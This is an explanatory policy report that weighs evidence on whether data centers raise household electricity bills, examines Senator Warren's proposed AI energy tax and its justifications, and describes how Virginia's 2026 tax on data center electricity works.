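Ten dollars is a modest part of the increase in Maryland bills. A household that paid $100 a month in 2021 would now pay $174 if its bill rose by the statewide 74%, and data centers' share of capacity costs would account for about a seventh of the extra $74.

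But capacity is only one way data centers affect bills. Wholesale power in PJM cost $67 billion in 2025, up from $43.5 billion in 2024, according to Utility Dive. Its breakdown implies that capacity accounted for about $8 billion of the increase and energy for nearly $14 billion. Data centers and costlier natural gas both pushed up energy prices, and the monitor's capacity estimates include neither effect.

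They also leave out new power lines. Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite an analysis that found that customers in seven PJM states bore $4.3 billion of transmission costs for connecting data centers in 2024. Utilities normally recover the cost of a line over decades, so the effect on a single year's bills is much smaller.

### States where demand grew faster

Across the country, states where electricity use grew faster between 2019 and 2024 generally had smaller price increases, and in some of them prices fell after adjusting for inflation. LBNL and Brattle, an economics consultancy, found this pattern in a 2025 study. They extended the work the next year, and Brattle's *Electricity Price Trends* (2026) describes the findings as largely the same. LBNL and Brattle's *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026), a conference presentation, adds that a state with many data centers does not appear to be an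 exception.

That is because utilities spent most of their extra money on replacing old poles and wires, which they would have done anyway, and a state with growing sales could spread that cost over more kilowatt-hours. New power plants were also fairly cheap during those years. The presentation warns, however, that "the past may not be a prelude", citing recent trends in PJM. In *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate*, analysts told E&E News that data centers are arriving when power plants and grid equipment cost much more than they used to.

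A comparison of states can't show that growth caused the lower prices. High prices may slow growth by encouraging people to install solar panels and buy less from the utility. California has 20,500 megawatts of small-scale solar, and LBNL found that falling sales there made price increases worse. California also spends heavily on preventing wildfires, which would have raised its prices even if sales had not fallen. A state may attract factories and data centers because it already has spare power plants and cheap electricity.

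The comparison also uses the average price for all customers. That average can fall while households pay more if the data center gets a low enough rate, as the earlier utility example showed. LBNL's figures show household rates rising faster than business rates, but they don't show that data centers are the reason.

Critics of Warren's tax have concluded too much from the state comparisons. Independent Women, a conservative advocacy group, concludes that "data centers are not driving up electricity prices", citing a study by the Institute for Energy Research, which favors free markets. The institute found that prices in the ten states with the most data centers were close to the average elsewhere. This is weak evidence about whether data centers raised prices, because companies look for cheap power when they choose a site. If a state's prices start below average and data centers raise them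 to the average, the comparison shows no difference.

The institute also found that between 2015 and 2025, prices rose by an average of 58% in the five states where electricity sales fell most, compared with 13% in the states where sales grew most. This agrees with LBNL and Brattle, but it has the same weaknesses, and most of the ten years came before PJM's capacity price jumped in June 2025.

Studies of individual utilities avoid some of these problems because they can compare what a data center pays with what it costs to serve. Rivera Rivota and colleagues describe one such study of data centers in California, Oregon, Virginia and Mississippi. It found that they paid at least what they cost to serve, and estimated the surplus for a typical 100-megawatt site at $3.4 million in 2025. That is about 0.4 cents for each kilowatt-hour the site would use if it ran at full power all year. The surplus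 would lower other customers' rates only if regulators make data centers pay up front for the grid upgrades they need.

In Mississippi, Earthjustice, an environmental law group critical of the state's data center policy, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It estimates that investments to serve data centers have already raised the average household bill at one utility, Entergy Mississippi, by up to $10.60 a month. Both findings can be right for a time, because a utility may start charging customers for a new plant before the data centers it serves are paying for much power. But the findings could also differ because the analysts disagree about which investments the utility made for data centers. Mississippi allows the contracts that might settle this to stay secret.

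### Old wires, storms and natural gas

Much of the increase in bills would have happened without data centers. US utilities invested $50.9 billion in local distribution in 2023, 160% more than in 2003. Rivera Rivota and colleagues attribute most of the growth to replacing old equipment, protecting the system against extreme weather and connecting wind and solar power. About 70% of the country's power transformers are at least 25 years old, and the price of copper has risen by roughly half since 2016.

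Disasters account for some of the largest increases. In California, wildfire costs add about 4 cents to the price of a kilowatt-hour. Florida's residential prices rose by 1.2 to 3.2 cents per kilowatt-hour after the hurricanes of 2024. For a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month, even a 1.2-cent increase adds $12 to the monthly bill, slightly more than the estimate for data centers in PJM.

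Natural gas has affected electricity prices in most of the country, because gas plants produce 43% of US electricity and often set the wholesale price. Rhodium Group's *Caught in the Current* (2026), a study of what has driven electricity prices since 2010, attributes the swings in gas prices between 2021 and 2025 to extreme weather and growing exports of liquefied natural gas. Those exports connect American buyers to the world market, so a war abroad can raise US electricity bills.

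Rhodium expects data centers to matter more over the next few years. It expects growing demand to help keep grid spending high until 2030, along with the need to replace old equipment and make the system more resilient. That will make the effects harder to separate. If a utility replaces a 40-year-old substation with a larger one because a data center is coming, someone has to decide how much of the cost is for repair and how much is for growth.

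Some states' rules requiring utilities to buy solar power have also added about a quarter of a cent per kilowatt-hour to retail prices. But large wind and solar farms that developers built because they were cheap appear to have lowered retail prices over the past five years.

### The Senate report of October 2026

In December 2025, Warren and two other Democratic senators, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland and Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, opened an inquiry into data centers and electricity costs. They wrote to Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and to CoreWeave, Digital Realty and Equinix, three smaller companies that rent out computing power or data center space.

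In their first replies, the companies promised to pay their "fair share" of electricity costs. The senators objected that the companies had not explained how, according to Axios' *Dems skeptical of Big Tech data center promises* (2026). Google pledged to cover the full cost of the electricity it uses, and Microsoft and Meta made similar commitments, according to the Miami Herald's *Elizabeth Warren sounds the alarm on AI's soaring power use*. Amazon pointed to research it had commissioned, which "failed to find evidence that residents are subsidizing our data centers".

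A tech company's promise to pay for its own electricity does not address most of the dispute. A data center can pay for every kilowatt-hour it uses and still raise the capacity price for everyone else in PJM. *Warren, Senators Secure New Commitments from Big Tech on Electricity Costs* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, similarly criticizes the companies for not ensuring that families would stop paying for costs associated with data centers.

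The senators' staff then asked the companies for more information and interviewed employees. Their report, published in October 2026, found that none of the seven companies accepted that it should pay for new power infrastructure needed only because of its data centers, according to InternetUA. The companies said they would cover the direct cost of serving their own sites, but argued that other customers should pay part of the cost of new power plants and lines because those customers could benefit too.

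In the headline of a press release listed by Targeted News Service, Warren said the companies revealed "They Are Not Paying Their Full Costs". That goes further than their answers, because a company can reject a general rule about who pays for new plants and still pay enough under the rates that apply to it. The answers do show that the seven companies and the senators disagree about what a full share is, and that the companies' pledges won't settle the question.

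In the report's Louisiana example, the utility Entergy wants to buy a power plant in Richland Parish, where Meta plans a 4,500-megawatt data center. The purchase could add $8 to $13 to the average customer's monthly bill. Analysts believe Entergy wants the plant mainly because of Meta, but Meta denies that its project is responsible for the cost. The example is more useful than the national averages because it concerns one plant and one very large customer. But the estimate is still a forecast, and it depends on what Entergy would have done if Meta had gone elsewhere.

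Nondisclosure agreements make such cases hard for outsiders to check. The senators found that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft routinely sought them for data center projects, which limited public scrutiny of electricity rates and tax breaks. Microsoft told the senators it would stop asking local governments for these agreements, and Amazon announced a similar policy. Google and Meta did not agree to stop.

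### Blaming the utilities

Some critics think the argument about data centers distracts from a larger problem. John Farrell is a co-director of the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which campaigns for local control of the economy, including energy. In *Are Data Centers to Blame for Rising Electricity Prices?*, Farrell (2026) argues that bills would keep rising even if nobody built another hyperscale data center. He blames a roughly century-old system that gives each utility a monopoly over its area. He writes that rates have risen 30% in five years and that the typical household pays an extra $300 a year.

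Farrell thinks monopoly gives utilities strong incentives to work against the public's need for clean, cheap power. He wants individuals and communities to produce more of their own electricity with solar panels and batteries. A utility's profit depends on how much it builds, so it has little reason to welcome a customer's solar panels if they would make a new plant unnecessary. Farrell still puts some blame on data centers, because he thinks utilities' preparations for them threaten to raise costs further.

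Recent requests for higher rates partly support this view. Investor-owned utilities asked regulators for a record $18.2 billion in rate increases in 2025, up from $8.2 billion in 2019. Regulators approved 64% of the dollars that electric utilities requested between 2021 and 2025. Much of the money was for the local wires that Farrell's argument is about, and utilities would have wanted to replace many of those even without data centers.

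The monopoly system doesn't easily explain why prices began rising faster when they did, because it was already in place between 2019 and 2024, when residential prices roughly kept pace with inflation. It also has little to do with the jump in PJM's capacity price, because power plant owners compete in that auction. Farrell's argument better explains how costs reach households once a utility has decided to spend the money. That is also a reason to doubt that a tax on data centers alone would lower bills.

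### Where the causal claim is well supported

The claim that data centers have raised household bills in PJM since June 2025 is well supported. The monitor's estimates could be wrong by billions of dollars and the effect would still be substantial. Maryland's consumer advocate and the utility regulator in Washington, D.C., have also named data centers as one cause of higher bills. Elsewhere, it is plausible that data centers have raised bills for customers of some utilities, such as Entergy's in Louisiana and Mississippi, but that depends on disputed judgments about why the utility bought or built a plant.

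The evidence that data centers raised household bills nationwide before 2025 is weak. Most of the evidence for those years suggests that growing demand held average rates down slightly. Electricity prices rose faster than inflation in 2025, but gas, storms and old equipment also raised costs, and one year of national data isn't enough to tell how much data centers added.

The most specific part of Warren's claim, about people who "live near one of these large data centers", is also the weakest. Being close did matter in the auction for 2025–26, when the capacity price was $444 in the part of PJM that includes most of Virginia and $270 in most other areas. In the auction for 2028–29, the price is $325 everywhere in PJM. A family in a New Jersey town with no data centers will pay the same price for capacity as a family living next to a data center in Virginia, if both buy it at the auction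 price.

Future bills are already partly set, because PJM has held its main auctions for every year until May 2029. The price in each of the last three was above $320. A 2024 study that McCullough cites projected that data centers could raise Virginia's rates by as much as 70% within a decade. But that projection assumes no new investment in power plants or transmission, and Virginia's utilities are already building both.

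## Why AI companies should pay, and the objections

Warren (2026), in *Why We Need to Tax AI*, combines four principles: companies should pay for the harm they cause, the public deserves a return on what it contributed to AI, the richest should pay the most, and tax law should stop favoring machines over workers. A reader could accept any one and reject the rest. The principles also suggest different taxes, and only the one about harm suggests anything close to a tax on electricity.

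### Paying for harm

The premises of the argument about harm are that data centers raise other people's electricity bills and that anyone who imposes a cost on others should cover it. If both are true, data centers should pay the amount they add to bills, and the money should go to the customers whose bills rose.

The tax rate would then depend on measured harm, so it would be high where the grid is short of power plants and zero where a data center lowers other customers' electricity prices. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026) estimates that existing data centers have raised wholesale prices by 2% to 6% on average nationwide, and by much more near the main clusters. A single federal rate would be too high in some places and too low in others.

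Independent Women's *Why We Don't Need to Tax AI* (2026) objects that Warren is unclear about how the revenue would reach families. Congress could settle that later if the tax is meant to share AI's gains, but if it is meant to compensate affected customers, it fails unless the money reaches them.

A tax on energy use would also miss many of the companies responsible. Most of the cost that PJM's market monitor attributes to data centers comes from ones that haven't opened, which would owe nothing. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) mentions reserved capacity as another possible tax base. Taxing it could start before a site opens, and would discourage companies from reserving power they may never use.

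Economists have a deeper objection, which is that a higher price moves money from buyers to sellers, whereas pollution such as smoke damages people's lungs and benefits nobody. In PJM's auctions, power plant owners are the sellers, so a government that wanted to reverse the transfer could tax their windfall instead of data centers' electricity.

Lee and Schmalz (2026), in *Data Centers and Electricity Bills*, use a simple model to work out when a data center harms households by raising the price of electricity. In the model, the supply of electricity is fixed, so a new data center raises its price. Households that can borrow enough to pay the higher bill end up no worse off, because the model assumes that the utility's revenue eventually comes back to them. Households at their borrowing limit have to cut other spending. That lowers the value of their homes, which secure their loans, so they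 can borrow even less and have to cut spending again.

A rebate at the time of the high bills prevents this. The share of the bill that the household needs back is

*α* = 1 − *A*/*B*

where *B* is the higher bill and *A* is what the household can put toward it, from cash and borrowing, without cutting its other spending. If the bill is $300 and the household can find $240, *α* is 20%, and a $60 rebate is enough.

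The model assumes that the revenue returns to households, which favors data centers. A tenant in Baltimore is unlikely to get back much of a power plant owner's profit, so the model probably understates the harm to people like her. Its result also supports larger rebates for households that are short of cash, rather than an equal payment to everyone.

### The public's contribution

Second, Warren argues that AI companies owe the public a share of their success because they built it on things the public supplied and never fully charged for. She lists human creativity, federal research, American land and the shared grid. In a video from her office, she goes further and says that AI's success "should belong to all of us".

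Land and the grid are the weakest items on Warren's list, because companies buy or lease their sites and pay for their electricity. They may pay too little, but saying so repeats the argument about harm.

Writing is a stronger example of a debt that AI companies owe. Developers trained GPT-3 on about 240 billion tokens, or fragments of text, and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, according to Faivre and Cen. Many of the people who wrote the text did not agree to this and were not paid. But in a case that authors brought against Anthropic, a court held that training on copyrighted books was fair use, so the debt may be more moral than legal. It is also owed to writers, not to the Treasury. A novelist might reasonably prefer a license fee to a new federal health program, and a novelist in Nigeria would get nothing from the program. Warren could reply that nobody can trace a chatbot's answer back to the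 millions of people who made it possible, so paying the public is the closest practical substitute.

The claim about research faces a different objection. Federal money also helped create the internet, and the government collects its return through ordinary taxes on the companies that use it. Muresianu points out in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel* that the corporate income tax already covers AI profits.

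Ramzanali replies that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, and were five of the six largest recipients among US public companies. He concludes that AI has "almost certainly" cost the public purse far more than it has contributed. But the $75 billion covers everything these companies do, not just AI, and some of it is tax that is only postponed, since a company that deducts a server's full cost this year has nothing left to deduct for it next year.

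If the public is a kind of investor in AI, the natural tax is a share of the profits or of the companies themselves. The LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* proposes a tax that AI companies would pay in newly issued stock. It cites a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to reseed oyster beds in the Chesapeake Bay.

Senator Bernie Sanders has introduced a bill along these lines that would impose a one-time tax equal to 50% of the stock of the largest AI companies. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026), a brief from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, reports estimates that the resulting fund would start at around $7 trillion and pay every American about $1,000 in its first year. An electricity tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour would raise less than $14 per household.

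The value of a company's stock also depends on how well the company does, in a way that its electricity use does not. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) favor public stakes in AI companies because the public gains a lot if AI transforms the economy and a little if it stalls. Under an electricity tax, a company that doubled its profits by switching to more efficient chips could pay less.

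### Ability to pay

The ability-to-pay argument is that the small group of people AI is making extremely rich should pay more of the cost of public programs, because giving up a million dollars is a smaller sacrifice for someone with a billion than for someone with two million.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes a version of this argument from inside the industry. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he predicted that AI would disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and would eventually be able to do everything. He expects enormous wealth alongside severe inequality, and calls progressive taxation, either general or aimed at AI companies, the "natural policy response".

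Amodei thinks the inequality he predicts would justify such taxes "on basic moral grounds". He also appeals to billionaires' self-interest, warning that if they don't support a good tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". He notes that John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of US economic output, equivalent to $600 billion today. Elon Musk already had about $700 billion, and Amodei can imagine AI producing fortunes well into the trillions. Warren's op-ed quotes his warning about wealth concentration that "will break society", but attributes it to tech executives without naming him.

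Amodei's willingness to have the government tax his own company makes his argument somewhat more credible, although predictions of vast AI wealth are also good publicity for a company that sells AI. His argument depends heavily on those predictions. He envisions an economy that grows by 10% to 20% a year, with single individuals holding appreciable fractions of its output. According to Roll Call, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in May that the "jobs apocalypse" he had feared looked less likely.

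Even if Amodei is right about the future, his argument supports taxes that rise with income or wealth. He does not propose taxing electricity, and he criticizes data center bans and "poorly designed wealth taxes" as answers to the wrong problem. Warren's wealth tax and higher capital gains rates fit his argument much better than her energy tax does, though he might object to their details.

Politicians often conflate ability to pay with responsibility for harm. In a white paper on Wyden's tax, the Senate Finance Committee (2026) predicts that the burden would fall mainly on "those causing the data center boom and most able to pay". For now, the companies causing the boom are largely the ones most able to pay. But a tax also has to work for the exceptions, such as a small company that borrows money to build a very large data center.

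### Machines and workers

Warren's fourth argument is that tax law rewards companies for replacing people with machines. If the government taxes labor more heavily than equipment, a company may automate a job even when the machine is no better than the worker, who is then out of work with almost no gain to the economy.

The best-known evidence is Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo's *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), which estimates that moving from the tax system of the 2010s to the best mix of taxes on labor and capital would raise employment by about 4%. Brookings' *Does the US tax code favor automation?* (2020), which summarizes an earlier draft of the paper, puts the effective tax on labor above 28.5% and the tax on equipment and software at about 5%.

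The Tax Foundation disputes this. Muresianu writes that the tax code "does not advantage automation", because companies can deduct wages in full and, until recently, often had to spread deductions for equipment over several years. Watson, in *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, cites a study of 17 countries between 1993 and 2007, which found that robots raised productivity and wages without reducing total hours worked. Evidence about factory robots may not apply to AI that does office work, but the same doubt applies to the estimates from 2020.

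An example from Wamhoff and colleagues helps show where the two sides differ. Two companies each spend $500,000 over ten years, one on a machine and the other on an employee. The first can buy the machine with a loan and deduct the full $500,000 at once, which saves it $105,000 at the 21% corporate tax rate. The second deducts $50,000 a year and saves $10,500 each time. If money earns 5% a year, those ten savings are worth about $85,000 at the start, about $20,000 less than the tax savings on the machine.

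That advantage comes from the loan, so a company that paid cash for the machine would not have it. The Tax Foundation is therefore right when companies buy machines with their own money, and Wamhoff and colleagues are right when companies borrow to buy them.

Official estimates show the same split. The Congressional Research Service's *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment* (2025) defines the effective tax rate as (*ρ* − *s*)/*ρ*, where *ρ* is the return an investment must earn before tax and *s* is the return savers require after tax. For corporate equipment, the rate is 9.3% if shareholders provide the money and −21.2% if lenders do. If savers require 5%, equipment must earn about 5.5% before tax with shareholders' money but only 4.1% with lenders' money, so the tax system subsidizes the borrower. The average effective rate across both kinds of finance is 3.3%.

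Payroll tax makes a larger difference in the example. Employers pay 7.65% on most wages, or about $38,000 on $500,000. Some of that comes back to workers as Social Security and Medicare benefits, so it isn't purely a penalty for hiring. But Warren is basically right that the law favors equipment over workers, mainly through the payroll tax and the treatment of debt.

The remedies are to cut payroll taxes, slow write-offs or limit deductions for interest. Payroll taxes provide about 36% of federal revenue, so cutting them would conflict with Warren's aim of raising more money for public programs. Slower write-offs would raise money, and Acemoglu and his coauthors favor them. An electricity tax would do little about the bias. An insurer that replaces its clerks with AI usually buys the service from another company, so the tax would only slightly raise the price it pays. A warehouse whose robots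 run on their own computers might not be affected at all.

### Five hard cases

Who should pay can depend heavily on which principle is applied. The table shows what three of the principles imply for five kinds of company, and how a tax on each kilowatt-hour that data centers use would treat the same companies.

| Company | Payment for harm | Public's share | Ability to pay | Electricity tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
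| Very profitable AI company that rents all its computing | Only through its rent | Large | Large | Only through its rent |
| Loss-making operator with a huge load | Large where power is scarce | None yet, unless in stock | Small | Large |
| AI data center that pays its full grid costs | Small or none | Large if profitable | Large if profitable | Full amount |
| Data center for hospital records or video | Same as for AI | Small | Depends on the owner | Full amount |
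| Aluminum smelter with the same load | Same as for a data center | Small | Depends on the owner | None |

The tax advantage for machines does not depend on how much electricity a company uses. A smelter can also write off its equipment, and a data center operator that is losing money may have to wait years until it has profits to deduct from.

AI companies that rent their computing are the most awkward case for Warren, who describes the energy tax as "going to the source". They may be the kind of company she wants to tax, but they would not receive a tax bill. The companies they rent from could raise the rent to cover the tax, though how much would depend on their contracts and on competition between providers.

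A data center operator that is losing money would still get a large tax bill. Warren could reply that a company should pay for the harm it causes even in a bad year. That is a good answer, but she would have to give up the claim that the tax targets companies that can afford it.

Microsoft has promised to pay higher electricity rates and fund grid upgrades, and Lee and Schmalz expect such policies to substantially reduce the harm to households. A company that paid its full grid costs and covered its effect on market prices would owe nothing more for harm. Warren would then have to base the case for taxing it on the public's contribution to AI or on the company's wealth.

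A hospital's data center can raise bills as much as an AI data center of the same size, but it owes much less to the world's writers. Exempting it would require distinguishing AI from other computing, which is difficult even within one company. Faivre and Cen ask whether the electricity a search engine uses counts as AI-related, since developers train models on data from people's searches. Video streaming raises similar questions, and a streaming company may be rich enough to owe a good deal under the ability-to-pay principle.

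If a data center and a smelter add the same demand in the same place, they raise the price of power by the same amount, so a tax on only the data center is hard to defend as payment for harm. The Tax Foundation makes a related complaint about proposals to deny some data centers full write-offs, which it thinks would draw "arbitrary lines" between companies. Warren could reply that data centers account for nearly all the recent growth in demand in PJM, but that reasoning would also justify taxing a new smelter and exempting a data center from 2005.

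### Choosing a tax before a purpose

Cases like these support a complaint from the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel argue that lawmakers have jumped to asking "which tax?" without settling what they want to accomplish and what a tax can do about it. They were responding to Wyden's August 2026 white paper, but their criticism also applies to Warren's energy tax.

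The main objection is that slowing AI down and raising money from it are conflicting goals. A tax high enough to reduce AI use sharply also shrinks the activity being taxed, and one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI.

Gordon and Patel would rather tax income from capital more effectively, because they expect most of AI's gains to go there. They cite a study by the economists Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner of how AI could affect the federal debt. Under official projections, the debt rises from 101% of annual economic output today to 175% in 2056. AI improves the outlook in every scenario in the study, but the debt still reaches about 126% in the best one. If the government taxed AI's gains to capital at ordinary rates, though, the debt would fall below its current share of output.

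Warren has a good reply to part of this objection, because her op-ed also proposes higher taxes on capital, which Congress could pass along with the energy tax.

Warren also argues against waiting for evidence of mass layoffs. In an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Sen. Warren Calls for AI Tax*, she says that Congress should act before people lose their jobs and health care, and that data centers already "have real impact". Even here, she gives the tax two purposes, to prepare for job losses and to address present harm.

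Faivre and Cen list three purposes for AI taxes: correcting harmful activity, sharing costs and gains more evenly, and paying for government oversight. They also note that the Senate can pass tax bills by a simple majority under its budget rules, while most regulation needs 60 votes. That may be a reason to use a tax when better policies are stalled there.

The energy tax can have only one rate in any given place, but its purposes require different rates. Suppose data centers in a region add 3 cents to other customers' costs for every kilowatt-hour they use. To compensate those customers, the tax should be 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. If new power plants open and the harm disappears, the right rate for compensation is zero, even if AI companies are richer than ever and Congress has come to rely on the money for health care.

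## How a tax on data center electricity works

A tax on data center electricity is a rate multiplied by the amount of electricity a site uses. The hard part is deciding which buildings to tax, who owes the money, and how to count power that a utility didn't sell. Virginia has settled most of these questions in law since Warren wrote her op-ed, but its tax has a flat rate, and she may want a rate that rises with size.

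### The basic calculation

The yearly tax on a site is

tax = *r* × *P* × *u* × 8,760

where *r* is the rate in dollars per megawatt-hour, *P* is the most power the site can draw in megawatts, *u* is the average share of that maximum it uses, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year.

Virginia charges 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $11 per megawatt-hour. A 500-megawatt data center that runs at full power all year uses 4.38 million megawatt-hours and owes about $48.2 million. If it averages 90% of full power, it owes $43.4 million.

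A fixed charge per kilowatt-hour is a larger percentage increase for a data center with cheap power. Virginia's rate adds 22% to the cost of electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour and 11% at 10 cents. A government could instead tax a percentage of a data center's electricity bill, as the Biden administration proposed for cryptocurrency mining.

### The proposed tax on cryptocurrency mining

In March 2023, President Joe Biden's administration proposed a tax on the electricity used to mine cryptocurrency, starting at 10% of the electricity's cost and rising to 30% in the third year. Miners run large numbers of computers around the clock, competing to earn newly issued coins. They would have owed the tax whether they owned or leased their computers, and would have had to report the amount, type and cost of the electricity they used. Miners that got power without using the grid would have paid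 the tax on its estimated cost.

The administration expected the tax to raise $3.5 billion over ten years. A House Republican said blocking the tax was one of his party's victories in the May 2023 debt limit deal. Biden proposed it again in 2024, but Congress never passed it.

Taxing data centers a percentage of what they pay for electricity has a drawback, because they often negotiate their prices in secret. Under a 30% tax, a 500-megawatt site running all year would owe $105 million if it paid 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, but $53 million if it negotiated a price of 4 cents. A discount that shifted costs to other customers would also cut the company's tax. Virginia's method avoids this problem, and it doesn't require anyone to estimate the value of power a company generates for itself.

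The mining tax was easier to target, though, because a machine built to mine bitcoin does nothing else, while a data center may train an AI model and store hospital records in the same building.

### Virginia's budget deal

Virginia's electricity tax came out of a fight over the state's sales tax exemption for data center equipment. Operators qualify for the exemption if they invest at least $150 million and create at least 50 well-paid jobs, with lower thresholds in some poorer areas. The exemption saved operators $928.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year, according to *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (Wingfield, 2026). By fiscal 2025 the saving had roughly doubled, to $1.94 billion.

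The state Senate wanted to end the exemption early, but the House of Delegates and Governor Abigail Spanberger wanted to keep it. Spanberger argued that ending it would break a promise to the industry. Democrats controlled both chambers and the governorship, and they had until 30 June 2026 to agree on a budget.

On 16 June the Virginia Senate's finance committee offered to keep the exemption and charge data centers a fee on their diesel generators instead. The fee would have been $35 to $45 per kilowatt of generator capacity, depending partly on emissions. Committee staff expected it to raise $582 million in the first fiscal year and $1.2 billion in the second, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026). An official of the electrical workers' union, which wanted the exemption extended, said the fee could harm the industry as much as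 repealing the exemption would.

Negotiators settled on the electricity tax three days later. Lawmakers passed it on 22 June, and Spanberger signed the budget on 30 June. The tax took effect the next day and will end on 30 June 2028 unless the legislature extends it. The state can keep no more than $600 million a year and must refund the rest to the operators.

The industry had long defended its tax break by threatening to build elsewhere. That threat had weakened because other states were considering their own restrictions, and Senate Democrats bet that they could now get more money from data centers, according to E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*. They did, but TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* describes the compromise as "essentially what industry lobbyists asked for". The figures mostly support this. The tax can raise at most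 $1.2 billion over two years, about a third less than the Senate's generator fee, and the exemption continues until at least 2035.

The exemption is also worth about three times as much as the tax. Operators reported $33.2 billion of exempt purchases in fiscal 2025 and saved about $58 million on each $1 billion of equipment. A company that bought several billion dollars' worth of computers for a 500-megawatt site would save more than it would pay in electricity tax over several years, and it would save again when it replaced them. In *Virginia's power tax exposes policy trade-offs*, an analysis for the Uptime Institute, Donnellan (2026) cautions against comparing the two totals too directly, because the companies reported the savings themselves and the figure includes both local and state taxes.

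The new tax applies even to operators that don't claim the exemption, as the National Law Review notes, so a company too small to qualify for the exemption can still owe the tax.

The bargain may not last the full two years. A legislative subcommittee has until 15 December 2026 to recommend changes to the exemption and other ways to raise money from data centers. In November, the legislature's auditors reported that the exemption had returned 22 cents in state revenue for each dollar it cost, according to Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026). Their 2024 estimate was 48 cents.

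### The effect of the $600 million cap

Virginia reaches its cap when data centers use about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, an average of about 6,230 megawatts. The auditors' 2024 report put the industry's use at about 5,050 megawatts, a figure based on forecasts of peak demand, according to News From The States. Even if data centers drew that much all year, the tax would raise only $487 million. The state's budget assumes the full $600 million in both years, so it depends on the industry's electricity use having grown by almost a quarter.

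If collections exceed the cap, each operator gets a refund in proportion to the tax it paid. Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption* (2026) gives the example of a year in which the state collects $650 million. The state would return $50 million, and a data center that paid 1% of the tax would get back $500,000. The state subtracts its administrative costs first and pays no interest.

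Above the cap, the industry owes a fixed $600 million, and each operator's share depends on how much of the total electricity it uses. If data centers used 70 billion kilowatt-hours, they would first pay $770 million and later get back about $170 million. The effective rate would fall from 1.1 cents to about 0.86 cents per kilowatt-hour, and would fall further as Virginia added data centers.

TaxProf Blog calls the tax "Pigouvian", meaning it charges companies for harm they do to others. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, thinks the aim was to raise just enough money to balance the budget, since a state that wanted to discourage data centers would have no reason to return the excess. The law firm's reading fits the details better. The rate is the same across the state and at every hour, so a data center that moves work from a hot summer afternoon to the middle of the night relieves the grid but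 saves no tax. The rate is also the same for wind and solar power as for power from gas.

In the opinion column *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*, Yancey (2026) warns that Virginia could acquire a stake in more data centers being built, because the tax helps pay for lower health insurance rates for 200,000 people. That concern is reasonable while collections are below the $600 million cap, since a new 100-megawatt site running all year adds $9.6 million to the state's revenue. Once collections pass the cap, another site adds nothing unless the cap is raised.

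### The first collections

The State Corporation Commission, which collects the tax, told senators in October that it had received only about $26 million of the roughly $100 million expected for electricity used in July and August, according to Scott (2026), in *New tax on data center power consumption takes effect slowly*. At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, $26 million implies an average load of about 1,600 megawatts, less than a third of the auditors' figure. Virginia's data centers almost certainly used more than that, so much of the tax was probably late.

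The tax raised much more in October, $66.5 million, bringing the total for the fiscal year to $91.4 million, as Schmidt (2026) reported in *Virginia runs $394 million ahead of revenue forecast through October*. The state now needs an average of about $64 million a month to reach $600 million by the end of June, and officials said in October that they were "optimistic", according to Kutner (2026), in *Spanberger's new data center energy consumption tax nets $25 million*.

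But October's total is probably a poor guide to later months. If it covered only electricity used in September, data centers would have averaged about 8,400 megawatts, far above other estimates, so it likely included overdue payments for the summer. Spread over July, August and September, the $91.4 million implies an average load of about 3,800 megawatts and roughly $360 million a year in tax. The state will fall well short of its target unless much of the tax for those months is still unpaid or data centers' electricity use grows quickly.

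### Where Virginia's money goes

The revenue goes into Virginia's general fund, which pays for most state services, and the law sets none of it aside for electricity customers or the grid. Spanberger said the deal would make sure the industry "does not drive up costs for Virginia families", according to Bloomberg Government's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Energy Tax on Data Centers* (2026). The tax by itself does little to keep that promise. The same budget deal includes rebates for electricity customers, but the money comes from Virginia's share of a regional carbon market.

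Cornett, a Republican legislator, plans to introduce a bill that would pay the proceeds of the tax to residential utility customers. Beyer (2026) reports in *Cornett says he'll introduce a bill to pass proceeds of the state's* that state Senate leaders think the bill is unlikely to get through the Democratic legislature. If the tax raised $600 million and the state divided it among roughly 3.3 million households, each would get about $180 a year. That would be a real help with a power bill, but the state would then need another source of money for health care.

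### Which buildings count

Virginia's tax covers buildings that mainly handle digital data and have equipment for at least one megawatt of power. That excludes an insurance company's headquarters with a server room in the basement. The tax applies to every kilowatt-hour a qualifying building uses, including for lights and air conditioning.

The one-megawatt threshold creates a similar jump. A site just below it owes nothing, while a site just above it that runs all year owes about $96,000, so an operator near the threshold has a good reason to stay below it. Congress could avoid the jump by exempting the first megawatt of every site. That would cost very little revenue, since it would save a 500-megawatt site 0.2% of its tax bill.

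Virginia also leaves out facilities that mainly provide internet access or communications services. Greenberg Traurig infers from this that AI data centers are the tax's main target. AI is probably why the legislature acted when it did, even though the definition also covers other computing.

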